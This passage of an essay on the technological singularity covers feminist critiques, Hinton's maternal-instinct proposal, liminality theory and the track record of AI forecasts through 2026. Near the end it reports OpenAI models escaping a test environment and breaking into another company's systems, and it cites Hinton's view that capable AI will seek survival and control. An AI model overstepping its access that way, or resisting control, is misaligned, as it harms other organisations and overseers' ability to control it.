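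In *Creating Room For A Singularity of Our Own* (2013), the literary critic Marleen Barr complains that discussions of the singularity leave out women and gender. She found gender discussed on two of the more than 600 pages of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Two of the 34 keynote speakers at Global Future 2045, a symposium held in June 2013, were women. That month the television host Charlie Rose discussed the singularity with three guests: the symposium's male founder, a male robot designer and a robot copy of the dead novelist Philip K. Dick. Barr observes that the discussion included a dead white man before it included living women.

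Barr prefers Sue Lange's novella *We, Robots* (2007), in which the "Regularity" replaces the singularity. An upgrade lets robots feel pain, and they begin to want ordinary human lives. The narrator, Avey, is a flying, egg-shaped household robot that looks after a baby. Avey has no gender, but one reviewer switched from "its" to "her" in the middle of a review, and another wrote "his". Barr takes these pronouns as evidence that readers assign gender automatically. A third reviewer saw nothing feminist in the book.

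Barr's counts show who was present and what Kurzweil chose to write about, but not that more women would have produced a different forecast. The omission matters more if differences between people affect what happens, for instance if only some can afford the technology. Jansen had raised this problem by asking which minds would be uploaded if the machines had space for only some. She expected them to be minds like those of the people who ran the laboratories.

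In the doctoral thesis *Imagining Techno-Transcendence*, the sociologist Emily Hoyle (2024) asks why audiences believe Kurzweil, examining his 2005 TED talk and a biographical account of him in Chip Walter's *Immortality Inc.* (2020). Walter describes a young Kurzweil who admires Tom Swift, the boy inventor of children's fiction, and who at seventeen shows his own musical machine on national television. Hoyle argues that such stories present him as a hero born with a gift for seeing the future, and that they play down his years among the people at MIT who were building that future and the friendships among the men who promote it.

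Hoyle compares Kurzweil's TED talk with Robert Boyle's seventeenth-century experiments. Boyle performed them before gentlemen whose word others would accept, and published detailed reports so that readers could feel they had been present too. In Hoyle's view, a TED talk similarly uses graphs and a selected audience to make millions of online viewers witnesses to something that has not happened yet. She notes that Kurzweil told his audience computers would disappear into clothing and the surroundings by 2010, but she was still typing her thesis on a 13-inch laptop.

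The comparison explains how a forecast can keep its authority after some of its dates have passed. But Hoyle did not study any viewers, so the three million views do not show how many people believed what they watched. She had planned to observe transhumanist conferences in the United States, but the pandemic prevented it, and her evidence is limited to what speakers and writers produced.

Her thesis also covers people who complicate the picture of transhumanism as a men's project. One is Martine Rothblatt, a transgender woman and entrepreneur, who has argued that sex should not confine a person and that, eventually, the body need not either. Rothblatt sees leaving the body behind as part of a continuing struggle for freedom from it. Hoyle criticises how Rothblatt uses race in this argument. Even so, the wish to escape the body is evidently not limited to people who have always been comfortable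 in theirs.

### The machine as a woman

A different group of feminists, the cyberfeminists of the 1990s, welcomed the machines. In *Zeros + Ones* (1997), the British philosopher Sadie Plant argued that computing had always been women's work. Ada Lovelace wrote about programming Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine in the 1840s, and Babbage borrowed the engine's punched cards from the weaving loom. Later, women worked as telephone operators, typists and human "computers". Plant drew on the philosopher Luce Irigaray, who held that men had treated women as goods and instruments. Plant argued that machines had been in the same position as women, and that both would escape it when machines began to act for themselves. In her account, man thought he was using them but was only a temporary part of the process.

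Amy Ireland's "Black Circuit" (2017) connects gender with runaway growth. In her account, the pairing of man and woman works like a thermostat, correcting every disturbance and keeping society as it is. When woman is paired with machine instead, she argues, each output feeds back and enlarges the next until the system that produced it breaks apart. This is recognisably Good's loop, but Ireland makes it feminine and does not mourn what it leaves behind.

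Neither Jansen nor Plant explains how this would happen or when, so their claims are far weaker as forecasts than Good's. They are useful because they show how loosely gender is tied to the machine. Jansen sees the self-improving computer as a son born to fathers alone, while Plant sees it as an ally of women. Jansen herself reports that programmers gave some software female names, such as Eliza, but used male pronouns for robots. Because the same machine supports opposite readings, neither reading can be used to predict what it will do.

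Developments since 1997 have given little support to the hope that networks would favour women. Cave cites 2019 figures showing that women held just under a third of technical jobs at Netflix and about a fifth at Google and Microsoft.

### The hoax paper

*Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary*, submitted to a journal in 2018, combines most of these arguments. Boghossian, Lindsay and Pluckrose, who believed none of them, wrote it as "Stephanie Moore", a scholar who did not exist. It was one of about twenty hoax papers that the three sent to journals in gender studies and related fields to show that editors there would print nonsense if it attacked the right targets. The paper's thesis is that AI is dangerous because men are programming it with masculine reason, and that men fear it because it might treat them as they have treated women and minorities. Its proposed remedy is to give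 AI plural and irrational forms of knowledge.

According to the letter that Boghossian and colleagues reproduce, two reviewers for the journal, *Feminist Theory*, thought the paper "a strong piece", and the journal invited minor revisions. The only comments were requests to shorten the text and follow the house style. The paper was still under review when the hoax became public that October, and the journal did not accept it.

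Some of the paper's errors were easy to catch, and a careful reviewer should have asked for corrections. For example, the paper says that researchers call the event a singularity because masculine bias would root out any plurality, but the word comes from mathematics and physics.

But one round of review at one journal is a small sample, and the hoaxers sent no equally bad papers to journals in other fields for comparison. Some of the paper also made sense. It correctly cites the 2017 study of bias in word associations, and its account of men's fears is close to the one that Cave had already published in earnest. A hoaxer can state a reasonable idea without believing it, so the hoax is not evidence for or against that idea.

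### Does it matter who makes the forecast?

The main objection to all these readings is that whether a machine can design a better machine does not depend on the sex of the person who first said it could. The critics largely accept this. Jansen writes that the metaphors scientists smuggle into their work do not "negate or invalidate" their claims, and that judging AI as science is beyond her competence. Hoyle says she is not interested in disputing Kurzweil's theory of exponential growth.

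These critics answer that a forecast contains choices as well as facts. Somebody decides what to measure, which tasks count as intelligent, and whether a future without bodies would be a triumph or a disaster. Members of a narrow group are likely to overlook the same things and will find their own choices natural. Haraway's remedy, asking people in other social positions, is sensible here and doesn't require anyone to reject the forecast.

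The critics do not always keep to this modest position. In 2002 Jansen wrote about AI in the past tense and called the failure of its early, rule-based approach "a triumph for biology". In 2022 she acknowledged substantial progress but found the same "sandbox fantasies", only more extravagant. She was right that they were extravagant, but anyone who concluded from this that little would come of the technology would have been badly surprised by its progress over the next four years.

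### Hinton's mothers

The critics' answer is most convincing when a gendered image of AI becomes a proposal for how to build it. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI "maternal instincts". Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports his argument that a clever machine will soon adopt two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control, and that people will not be able to dominate something more intelligent than themselves. Hinton knew of only one case in which the less intelligent party controls the more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby". He had earlier put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%.

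The proposal is strongest on stability. A superintelligence could presumably rewrite itself, so it might remove any rule that it merely obeys. Hinton replies that most caring mothers would not want to lose their maternal instinct, because they don't want their children to die. A machine that really cared about people would have the same reason to keep caring about them.

The difficulty is building in the care, which Hinton said he did not know how to do. The example is also less reassuring than it sounds. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but she decides where it lives and what it eats. Babies also grow up and take over their own lives, whereas people would depend on a superintelligence permanently. Maternal care is also conditional rather than a fixed instinct, and a faithful copy of it would be conditional too. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy showed in *Mother Nature* (1999)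 that maternal care varies with circumstances, that mothers under pressure have sometimes abandoned infants, and that human mothers have always depended on help from others.

Hinton's image also assumes that the mother wants nothing for herself. Lange's novella is about this assumption. Its robot nursemaid, Avey, asks for a pad and pen to learn to draw, and thinks "14 years of unpaid service" should have earned them. Fiction is not evidence about real machines, but anyone who designs a machine to care for people still has to decide what else it may want.

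The replies from people working in AI hardly mentioned gender. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who built the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, called Hinton's proposal "the wrong way to frame it" and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. She objected to people becoming babies, whoever the parent is. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of his own plan, in which engineers build in objectives and guardrails, including submission to humans and empathy. But a submissive machine would differ from a motherly one, since a good mother often refuses what her child demands. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, preferred to build cooperative relationships between people and AI, which would require the machine to treat people as partners even after it became far more capable than them.

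## The singularity as a threshold between human and machine

Hinton's comparison of AI and humans to a mother and baby treats them as separate beings. Other writers expect the line between people and machines to disappear, and they describe the present as a threshold between a human age and whatever comes next. They borrow their vocabulary from the anthropology of ritual. Their main term is liminality, from the Latin *limen* (threshold), which means the state of someone who has left one social position and not yet entered the next.

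### Van Gennep's doorways

In *The Rites of Passage*, the ethnographer Arnold van Gennep (1909) found the same order in ceremonies for birth, puberty, marriage and death. Rites of separation detach a person from the old position, rites of transition follow while the person belongs to neither the old position nor the new one, and rites of incorporation settle them in the new one. Van Gennep did not claim that every ceremony has all three in full, and DeConick (2011), in *Mellon Seminar Reflection 11*, defends him against later simplifications by quoting his remark that the three types "are not always equally important or equally elaborated". A funeral, for example, is largely about separation and a wedding about incorporation.

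Van Gennep's thresholds were often physical places. Thomassen points out in *The Pivoting of the Sacred* that van Gennep introduced the liminal in a chapter about crossing territory, where he discussed the doors of houses and the borders between peoples. Such places often had guardians, like Janus, the two-faced Roman god of doorways. A traveller in a border zone is between two existing countries.

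Van Gennep also strongly criticized the idea that a revolution could suddenly replace everything that came before it. He thought change follows recurring sequences, like the seasons. A singularity would happen once, without precedent, so it is close to the kind of event he distrusted.

### The night before a chief takes office

The anthropologist Victor Turner concentrated on the middle phase in *Liminality and Communitas*, a chapter of his 1969 book *The Ritual Process*. People in this phase are "betwixt and between" the positions that law and custom assign. Ritual often likens them to the dead or to children in the womb. They typically own nothing, dress alike and obey their instructors, and they treat one another as equals whatever their rank outside. Turner called this bond communitas.

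One of his examples is the installation of a senior chief among the Ndembu of Zambia. The night before, the chief-elect enters a hut of leaves about a mile from the capital village. The hut's name comes from the word for dying, because he dies there as a commoner. He and a ritual wife, wearing only ragged waist-cloths, sit crouched in shame while others wash them with medicines. Kafwana, the headman of a people whom the first chief conquered, cuts the chief-elect's left arm where the royal bracelet will go the next day. Kafwana calls him a mean and selfish fool, and tells him to share his food, judge cases fairly and give up witchcraft.

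Anyone the chief-elect has wronged may then insult him in as much detail as they like. He must listen in silence with his head down, and he may not hold the insults against them later. Kafwana and the village headmen push him about, send him to fetch firewood and keep him awake. The next day he becomes chief with full pomp.

Turner thought the ordeal partly destroys the man's old status and partly restrains him from abusing the new one. It can do this because everyone involved knows what a chief is. There have been chiefs before, the office is vacant, and the village will still exist after the ordeal.

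Turner also found similar qualities outside ritual, in monks, court jesters, hippies and small nations, and he admitted that his examples were an "ill-assorted bunch". They are so varied that the singularity would be likely to fit among them.

The closest item on Turner's list is the millenarian movement, whose members expect a perfect age to arrive soon. Turner thought such movements mostly appear when large groups are passing from one cultural state to another, which is how believers in the singularity see the present. But he also wrote that members often give up or destroy their property, wear the same clothes, abolish rank and obey a prophet completely, and that many of them are poor and uprooted. This description fits the singularity less well, because belief in it is strongest in Silicon Valley, where people have kept their property and job titles.

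### Mareš's liminal zone

Petr Mareš, a Czech writer on digital culture, applies Turner's idea directly to the singularity in *Technological Singularity* (2026), published in the journal *Cargo*. He calls his method a critical essay. He interprets other people's books, including Geraci's comparison with the apocalypses, and did no fieldwork. He used ChatGPT and Claude to help with research and translation, and says he checked the results against the original sources. The closest he comes to data is a footnote reporting that most of the students he asked about immortality said mortality is what mainly motivates people.

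For Mareš, the singularity is a "liminal zone" in which the boundaries between human and technology, and between science and faith, dissolve. Humanity stands on a threshold beyond which its existing identity no longer holds. On the other side is what he calls the metahuman, a digital being that results from merging human consciousness with a machine. He finds four motifs of myth in the story:

1. **Prophecy.** Someone predicts the singularity.
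2. **Identity crisis.** Human beings lose their exclusive position.
3. **Liminal phase.** Humanity changes into something else.
4. **Salvation.** People leave biology behind and live on as posthumans.

These motifs fit Kurzweil well, but not *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which superintelligence causes extinction. Mareš discusses that book and treats hope and fear as complementary myths that make each other more believable, but his list of motifs covers only the hopeful one.

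The motifs are also loose enough to fit events that nobody considers mythical. Before the euro arrived, its supporters predicted prosperity and its opponents feared for their national identity. For some weeks in early 2002, shops accepted both the old currencies and the euro. Most plans for a large change include a prediction, a worry about identity, an awkward middle period and a promised benefit, and some of those changes happen on schedule.

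Mareš also uses the word "liminal" too broadly. He applies it to a stage between two ages, to the blurring of categories, and to the middle ground between paradise and catastrophe, which he thinks is the most probable future. Turner connected the first two senses, because people who are between stages often don't fit any category. But the middle ground between two forecasts is not a stage that anyone passes through, and the study of ritual provides no reason to think a moderate forecast is more likely than an extreme one.

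He writes that what matters is how the story works as a myth, not whether the singularity will occur. This is a reasonable limit for an essay of this kind, but he does not keep to it. He calls Vinge's 1993 forecast "remarkably prescient" and, in his conclusion, calls the singularity's promises "unfulfillable". Both are judgements about technology, which an interpretation of the story can't support.

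### Turkle's objects between mind and thing

Sherry Turkle, who studies people and technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a smaller claim with better evidence. In *The Second Self*, first published in 1984, Turkle (2005) reports that people experience computers as being on the border between the inanimate and the animate, and as both part of the outside world and an extension of the self. One user said that when her handheld computer crashed, "it was like a death".

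Turkle's *What Are We Thinking About When We Are Thinking About Computers* draws on her observations of hundreds of children over about twenty years to explain why children turn to psychology to understand electronic toys. A child can understand a bicycle from its pedals and gears, but a child who opens an electronic toy finds only a chip, a battery and some wires, which don't show how it works. So the child asks instead whether the toy knows things, has feelings or cheats.

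Turkle's example is Merlin, a toy programmed to play noughts and crosses perfectly except for an occasional slip. Seven-year-old Robert watched a friend beat Merlin and then tried the same trick. This time Merlin did not slip, the game ended in a draw, and Robert called it a "cheating machine". He was wrong about the program, but his reasoning was sensible, because the same moves had produced a different result and he could see no mechanism that would explain it. Adults now face a similar problem with large neural networks, which are hard to understand even for the people who train them.

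Knowing how to program did not remove the confusion. According to Psychotherapy Networker, a sixth-grader told Turkle that when you program a computer, a little piece of your mind becomes "a little piece of the computer's mind". But she could write the rules herself, so she remained in charge of the machine.

In these cases the machine, rather than humanity, falls between categories. Merlin did not fit neatly among people or things, but it was not turning from a thing into a person. An object can be confusing for as long as it exists without undergoing a transition. Turkle's evidence therefore supports Mareš on blurred categories, but not on a transition between two ages.

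The confusion can also fade. In a 1995 passage from Elon University's collection of predictions, Turkle wrote that people had come to grant computers some intelligence and now disputed whether they could be alive. Turkle (2004) recalled that the idea of the mind as a program was controversial in 1984, and said that such comparisons had since become banal. People moved the boundary and carried on, which counts against the assumption that a blurred line between people and machines must end a human age, although a toy is a far smaller challenge than a machine that can outthink everyone.

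### Comparing humanity with the chief

Here is how the singularity compares with the Ndembu rite:

| | The chief's installation | The singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Who is initiated? | One man, whom the community has accepted as chief | Everyone, or only those who merge with machines |
| Who guides them? | Kafwana and the headmen, who know the rite | Nobody who has been through it |
| Is the far side known? | Yes, earlier chiefs held the office | No, and the forecasts conflict |
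| Does anyone return? | Yes, the next day, to the same village | No, because society changes too |

The difference in the first row is the least serious. Van Gennep's rites of passage included harvest and new year ceremonies, which involve a whole group, and Turner later wrote about "public liminality", in which a community responds together to war, famine or plague.

The other three differences arise because, while an initiate enters a position that the elders hold or that people the elders knew have held, nobody holds the position that comes after a singularity. No one can therefore teach others how to occupy it or recognise when the passage has gone wrong. There is also no settled society to take the initiates back, the step van Gennep called incorporation.

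Bjørn Thomassen found the same difficulty in 2012, when he applied Turner's ideas to political revolutions. In a ritual, people know that they will leave the liminal state, and they have "ceremony masters" to lead them through it. When a whole order collapses, the future is unknown and no one has made the passage before. Thomassen argued that this attracts "self-proclaimed ceremony masters" who claim to have seen the future and who keep their position by prolonging the crisis.

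He compared the worst of them to the trickster of folk tales, a homeless stranger who wins over a village with jokes and stories and has no stake in what happens to it. His main evidence is an account of the Bolsheviks by the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who called their leaders adventurers with no love for the people they ruled.

Thomassen's argument helps explain why so many people offer to guide others through the singularity. When nobody has experience, people can mistake confidence for it. But a critic needs evidence of motive to call a particular forecaster a trickster. Kurzweil has published dates that could embarrass him, and someone who profits from confusion would be unlikely to do that. The critics have not been through a singularity either, so a critic who is certain that nothing lies ahead is also a self-appointed guide. Listeners have to judge both forecasters and critics by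 evidence that other people can check.

The comparison with the chief works better if the machine is the initiate. Turner describes the novice as a blank slate on which elders write the knowledge of the group. Similarly, developers train a model on human writing and try to give it good values before it has much power. Kafwana's command to the future chief, "You must not be killing people!", could also appear in the instructions for an AI system.

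But the Ndembu know their candidate and can list his past faults to his face. They also don't rely on the lecture alone. Kafwana has the right to confer the royal bracelet, treats it with medicines from time to time, and hides it when there is no chief, so even a chief in office depends on someone he outranks. A superintelligence might not depend on anyone in this way, and it could ignore the lecture.

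### Permanent liminality

Turner noticed that an in-between state can last. Monks keep the poverty, obedience and celibacy of initiates for life, so for them transition has become "a permanent condition". The sociologist Arpad Szakolczai uses a similar idea to describe modern society. In *Permanent (trickster) liminality* (2017), he defines permanent liminality as a temporary suspension of normal life that has become permanent. He had earlier compared it to a film stopped at one frame.

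In Szakolczai's account, people who have lost their stable customs imitate one another for guidance. The imitation turns into rivalry, and tricksters gain influence because they alone stay detached. Most people eventually forget what normal life was like. He does not think anyone can reason their way out, and he recommends relying on the heart, as the philosopher Blaise Pascal understood it. In *Permanent Liminality and Modernity*, he extends the diagnosis to the whole modern world, which he thinks people experience as theatrical and without direction.

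*The Technologisation of the Social* (O'Connor and Benţa, 2022) collects essays that apply these ideas to digital technology. In the introduction, O'Connor argues that people now depend on digital systems for their basic functioning. He compares the result to the historian Lewis Mumford's "megamachine", a society organised as if it were one machine. In his chapter for the volume, *Digital Affordances and the Liminal*, the philosopher Stephen Turner (2021) notes that traditional liminal states involved sacred objects, whereas there are many digital worlds and people choose which to enter. He thinks that rituals and digital worlds nevertheless both reorganise people's thinking without their noticing. This choice still matters, because Ndembu novices could not leave their ritual at will.

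Kurzweil's exponential curve fits the idea of permanent liminality better than that of a rite of passage. An exponential has no point where it suddenly turns upward, so people living on one would always feel that they were about to cross a threshold and would never reach the other side. Von Foerster's hyperbola is more like a rite of passage because it reaches infinity at a specific date.

It is hard to say when Szakolczai's idea of permanent liminality applies. He holds that people inside it can't see it, so anyone who denies being in it seems to confirm the diagnosis. He also traces it to eighteenth-century European thought. If normal life has been suspended for that long, nobody alive has known anything else, and it is unclear which two states they are supposed to be between.

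Some of the examples are also slight. *Irrational and stressful algorithms*, a VoegelinView essay from the same school of thought, discusses toilet lights that go out too soon and lift doors that close on people's shopping, and argues that such devices enslave people to the logic of the machine. These faults are annoying, but a longer timer would fix them.

### Is there another side?

Calling the present liminal implies a forecast that a new settled state will follow. Van Gennep could identify the middle of a rite because he knew how it ended. Someone in the middle of an unfinished change doesn't know whether it will lead to a new settled state, continue, or slow down and leave most of life recognisable, as Modis's S-shaped curve would suggest. Saying that the singularity has already begun raises the same difficulty. Anyone who also accepts the strong version of Vinge's claim can't consistently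 say that a new settled state lies beyond the singularity.

Extinction is the hardest outcome to describe as a rite of passage. The chief-elect dies only symbolically and leaves the hut the next day. If machines killed everyone, there would be no third phase, and words like "passage" and "transition" would make the prospect sound much milder than it is.

The abstract of *Waiting for the Singularity* (2026), a paper for the American Academy of Religion's November meeting, suggests that people's ideas of AI's future come largely from how they imagine human beings, since they react to AI with panic, awe or resignation even though its abilities are uneven. AI reproduces the most intimate products of human culture in a form that seems to belong to someone else, which may well explain why people picture a god, a child or a mother on the other side of the threshold. Their reactions may still be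 proportionate, because uneven abilities can be very large.

Whether anything lies beyond the threshold matters most to people who act as if they were already crossing it. A rite suspends the ordinary rules for a limited time, and everyone knows when they will apply again. The guests at the Silicon Valley dinner whose host expected uploading to replace having children had no such assurance. Anyone who puts off having children or saving for old age until after the singularity will be worse off if it doesn't come. Mareš sees a similar danger for whole societies, which may leave present crises unsolved while they wait for a singularity that may never come.

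## Setting a date, from Vinge's forecast to the declarations of 2026

Henry Adams and von Foerster both dated the singularity by extending a curve through human history. Adams arrived at 1921, and von Foerster's formula gave a Friday in November 2026. Most later forecasters have instead named a year by which machines will be able to do a particular thing, which makes their forecasts easier to check.

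| Made in | Forecaster | What would happen | Due by | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | After five minutes of conversation, an average questioner would mistake a computer for a person at least 30% of the time | About 2000 | Came true late |
| 1965 | Good | People would probably have built an ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Wrong |
| 1988 | Moravec | A supercomputer would match the brain's speed, then a personal computer | About 2010, about 2030 | Both true early, on his estimate of the brain |
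| 1993 | Vinge | People would have the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Disputable |
| 1993 | Vinge | Superhuman intelligence would arrive, though not before 2005 | 2030 | Open |
| 1999 | Moravec | Robots would have human-level intelligence | About 2040 | Open |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky | His institute's AI would surpass people, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2020 | Wrong |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | Machines would reach human-level intelligence and pass the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
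| 2005 | Kurzweil | The singularity would arrive | 2045 | Open |

Turing's test was exact, but people still argue about when a machine first passed it. In 2014 a chatbot that pretended to be a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of the judges at an event in London, though many researchers dismissed it as a trick. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the same mark in more careful experiments in 2023. Turing had forecast the year 2000, so he was off by fourteen or twenty-three years, depending on which result counts.

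Nobody has built Good's ultraintelligent machine yet, so his forecast was off by more than a quarter of a century. He had called it only more likely than not, though, and a single miss doesn't prove that his judgement was bad. Yudkowsky's guess was about a tiny organisation's own project, and he warned that the date depended heavily on funding.

Vinge's deadline of 2023 was for the means to create superhuman intelligence, which could exist before the intelligence itself. When he died in March 2024, it was still unclear whether the deadline had been met. If someone builds a superhuman mind in 2029 by enlarging the neural networks of 2023, the means arguably existed in time, but they did not if it takes an idea that nobody had thought of by then. His latest date for the event itself, 2030, is easier to check, although he wrote only that he would be surprised if it came later.

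Kurzweil kept both dates, 2029 and 2045, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The 2029 date is unusually easy to check, because in 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a machine would pass a Turing test by then. Under their rules, three judges each spend two hours with every candidate, one of which is a machine. Machines already do well in shorter tests. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, questioners talked for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which had been told to play a character, and picked the machine as the human 73% of the time. The 2045 date is much harder to check, because there is no unit for measuring Kurzweil's prediction that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

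Kurzweil's shorter-range forecasts give some idea of how far to trust him. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of them and counted 86% as correct. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the predictions in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as one of five case studies. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong rated a little over 40% of the book's predictions for 2009 as true or nearly true, and a slightly larger share as false or nearly false. That success rate is respectable for specific claims made ten years ahead, but it is about half the rate he gave himself.

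### Ninety-five predictions

A handful of famous forecasts is too few to judge forecasters in general. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the largest early attempt to do so. It used 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature from 1950 onwards, of which 95 implied a date for human-level AI.

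Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median answer in a survey. If a forecast was only for superintelligence, or for something a little short of human ability, he used its date unadjusted. By these rules, Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 would become 2017, and a survey would count as one prediction however many people answered it. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled dozens of computer scientists, most of whom did not expect human-level AI within forty years. Their combined answers count for no more than one journalist's prediction that it was imminent. The database therefore gives a lot of weight to people who were keen to publish a date.

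The dates varied widely, with gaps of fifty years common and seven dates beyond 2100. But 34 of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The fifteen predictions that had failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. A popular explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too far off for anyone to prove the researcher wrong in time to matter.

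If people said in 1960 and again in 1990 that AI was twenty years away, at least one group was mistaken, so the clustering of forecasts around that figure is a reason to distrust any one of them. But it doesn't mean AI will always be twenty years away. Forecasts made between 2001 and 2010 with about this gap fall due between 2017 and 2035, and some of them may turn out to be right. Kurzweil, by contrast, has kept the date of 2029 that he gave in 1999. His forecast was for thirty years ahead, and about three of those years remain.

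Armstrong and Sotala offered a better reason for distrust, based on research into when experts have good judgement. Experts do well when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone predicting the first human-level AI gets no such practice. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", which takes money and hours, from insight, which takes a new idea. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but hardly anyone can predict when a new idea will come. Moravec forecast the grind of making faster chips very well, but the machines that matched his estimate of the brain's speed did not think like people, because somebody still had to work out what software to run on them.

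One of the paper's main conclusions, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, was wrong. It had suggested that expertise was worthless for these forecasts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column used to identify experts recorded how people had reached their predictions, in particular whether they had relied on expert authority. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same name, accepted the correction and noted that Grace had caught the mistake because the data were public.

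Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Group | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| People working on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, although some are very small. The people trying to build general intelligence make forecasts closer to those of the futurists than to those of their colleagues in AI. They may know something the others don't. But their optimism may instead be why they chose the field, since someone who thinks a goal is a century away is unlikely to spend a career on it.

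### Just in time to be saved

A more pointed suspicion is that forecasters choose dates they will live to see. The writer Kevin Kelly named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, and the journalist Joel Garreau. Under the law, most favourable predictions about future technology fall at about the latest date within the forecaster's lifetime. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes collected public predictions of mind uploading and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. She found that the years matched, but nobody kept the data.

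Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. They subtracted the forecaster's expected year of death from the predicted year of human-level AI. If the law were true, most results would be close to zero, but only 12 of the 55 were within five years of it.

AI Impacts looked at age instead. Under the law, a thirty-year-old forecaster should predict AI in about fifty years and a seventy-year-old in about ten, so the correlation between age and predicted waiting time should be strongly negative. In a later version of the same data, it was −0.017, practically zero.

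These results count against the law for human-level AI, but the law could still hold for uploading. Human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from death, but uploading might, so a forecaster who fears death has a stronger motive to predict an early date for uploading. Maes's lost list was about uploading, and nobody seems to have repeated the exercise.

Kurzweil's predictions can be read as fitting the law or as breaking it. He was 57 when *The Singularity Is Near* came out, and an American man of that age could expect to live to about eighty, which for him meant 2028. He predicts human-level AI only a year later. His date for the singularity, when he would be 97, is much too late to fit. But he doesn't expect to need the singularity to survive. He thinks medicine will begin adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy each year in the early 2030s, which is close to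 the date the law would predict.

### From forecast to announcement

After earlier forecasting the singularity, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in June 2025 that it had begun. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*. Vinge's horizon hides whatever lies beyond it, but Altman wrote that most of the path ahead "is now lit". He also described progress as one smooth exponential curve, which has no distinct point of takeoff, just as it has no "knee" of the kind Kurzweil described.

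Altman describes the singularity as a process in which "wonders become routine". It would be hard to find evidence against this, because he expects life to feel fairly normal while it happens. His forecast for the 2030s also rules out very little, since he wrote that the decade may not be wildly different in the most important ways but probably will be in other very important ways.

The essay's dated predictions are much easier to check than the rest. Altman expected systems that could work out novel insights to arrive in 2026, and they did. He thought robots that do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. He also thought the least likely part of the work was already done, in the discoveries behind models such as GPT-4. If he was right, the means to create superhuman intelligence arrived almost exactly when Vinge had forecast.

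Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and is now Altman's rival, said in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity" (Kahn, *Welcome to the singularity*, 2026). *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) reports that he repeated the claim in late July and added that AI was already superhuman at many things. He did not say how many things a singularity requires. If being superhuman at many things is enough, his claim is true but not very informative, because computers have been superhuman at arithmetic since the 1940s and at chess since the 1990s.

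Altman stated his position more plainly that month, when he told the podcast *Relentless* that "we're now, like, in the singularity". A few days earlier, OpenAI had revealed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get material that would help them with the test. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defines the term as the point at which the technology can improve itself. On a strict reading of that definition, the announcement was premature, because people were still directing and checking the research, as Axios noted in August. Altman himself had called the existing loop a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement.

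In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) asked Brian Jackson, an analyst at the Info-Tech Research Group, what would count as a real singularity. Jackson said it would take an AI that escapes human control, sets its own goals and can sustain itself. The models at Hugging Face were only pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. One advantage of Jackson's test is that a machine can fail it. But it tests for independence, which Good's intelligence explosion does not require, because a machine could design better machines at enormous speed while doing exactly what its owners asked.

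Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that anyone who accepts Altman's gradual version can treat each new ability as another sign that the singularity is here. Agreeing on a test would help, but perhaps only a little. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) describes two South African specialists who agreed on the test but disagreed about whether AI had passed it.

#### Hassabis's foothills

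Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, used more careful wording when he closed Google's developer conference in May 2026, saying that humanity was at "the foothills of the singularity". But he told Semafor that by the singularity he means "the era that we're in", which would imply that it has already begun.

Hassabis repeated the idea at Stanford, this time with a date. McDowell (2026) quotes him as saying that in ten years people will realise they were standing in the foothills now. This can be checked in 2036, but only by someone who knows what to look for. His forecast of artificial general intelligence is more definite. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he thinks it could arrive within four years, or sooner. He has also said that it could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and come ten times faster. If it hasn't arrived by the middle of 2030,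 he was too optimistic, although he said only that it could.

#### Stripe's first of January

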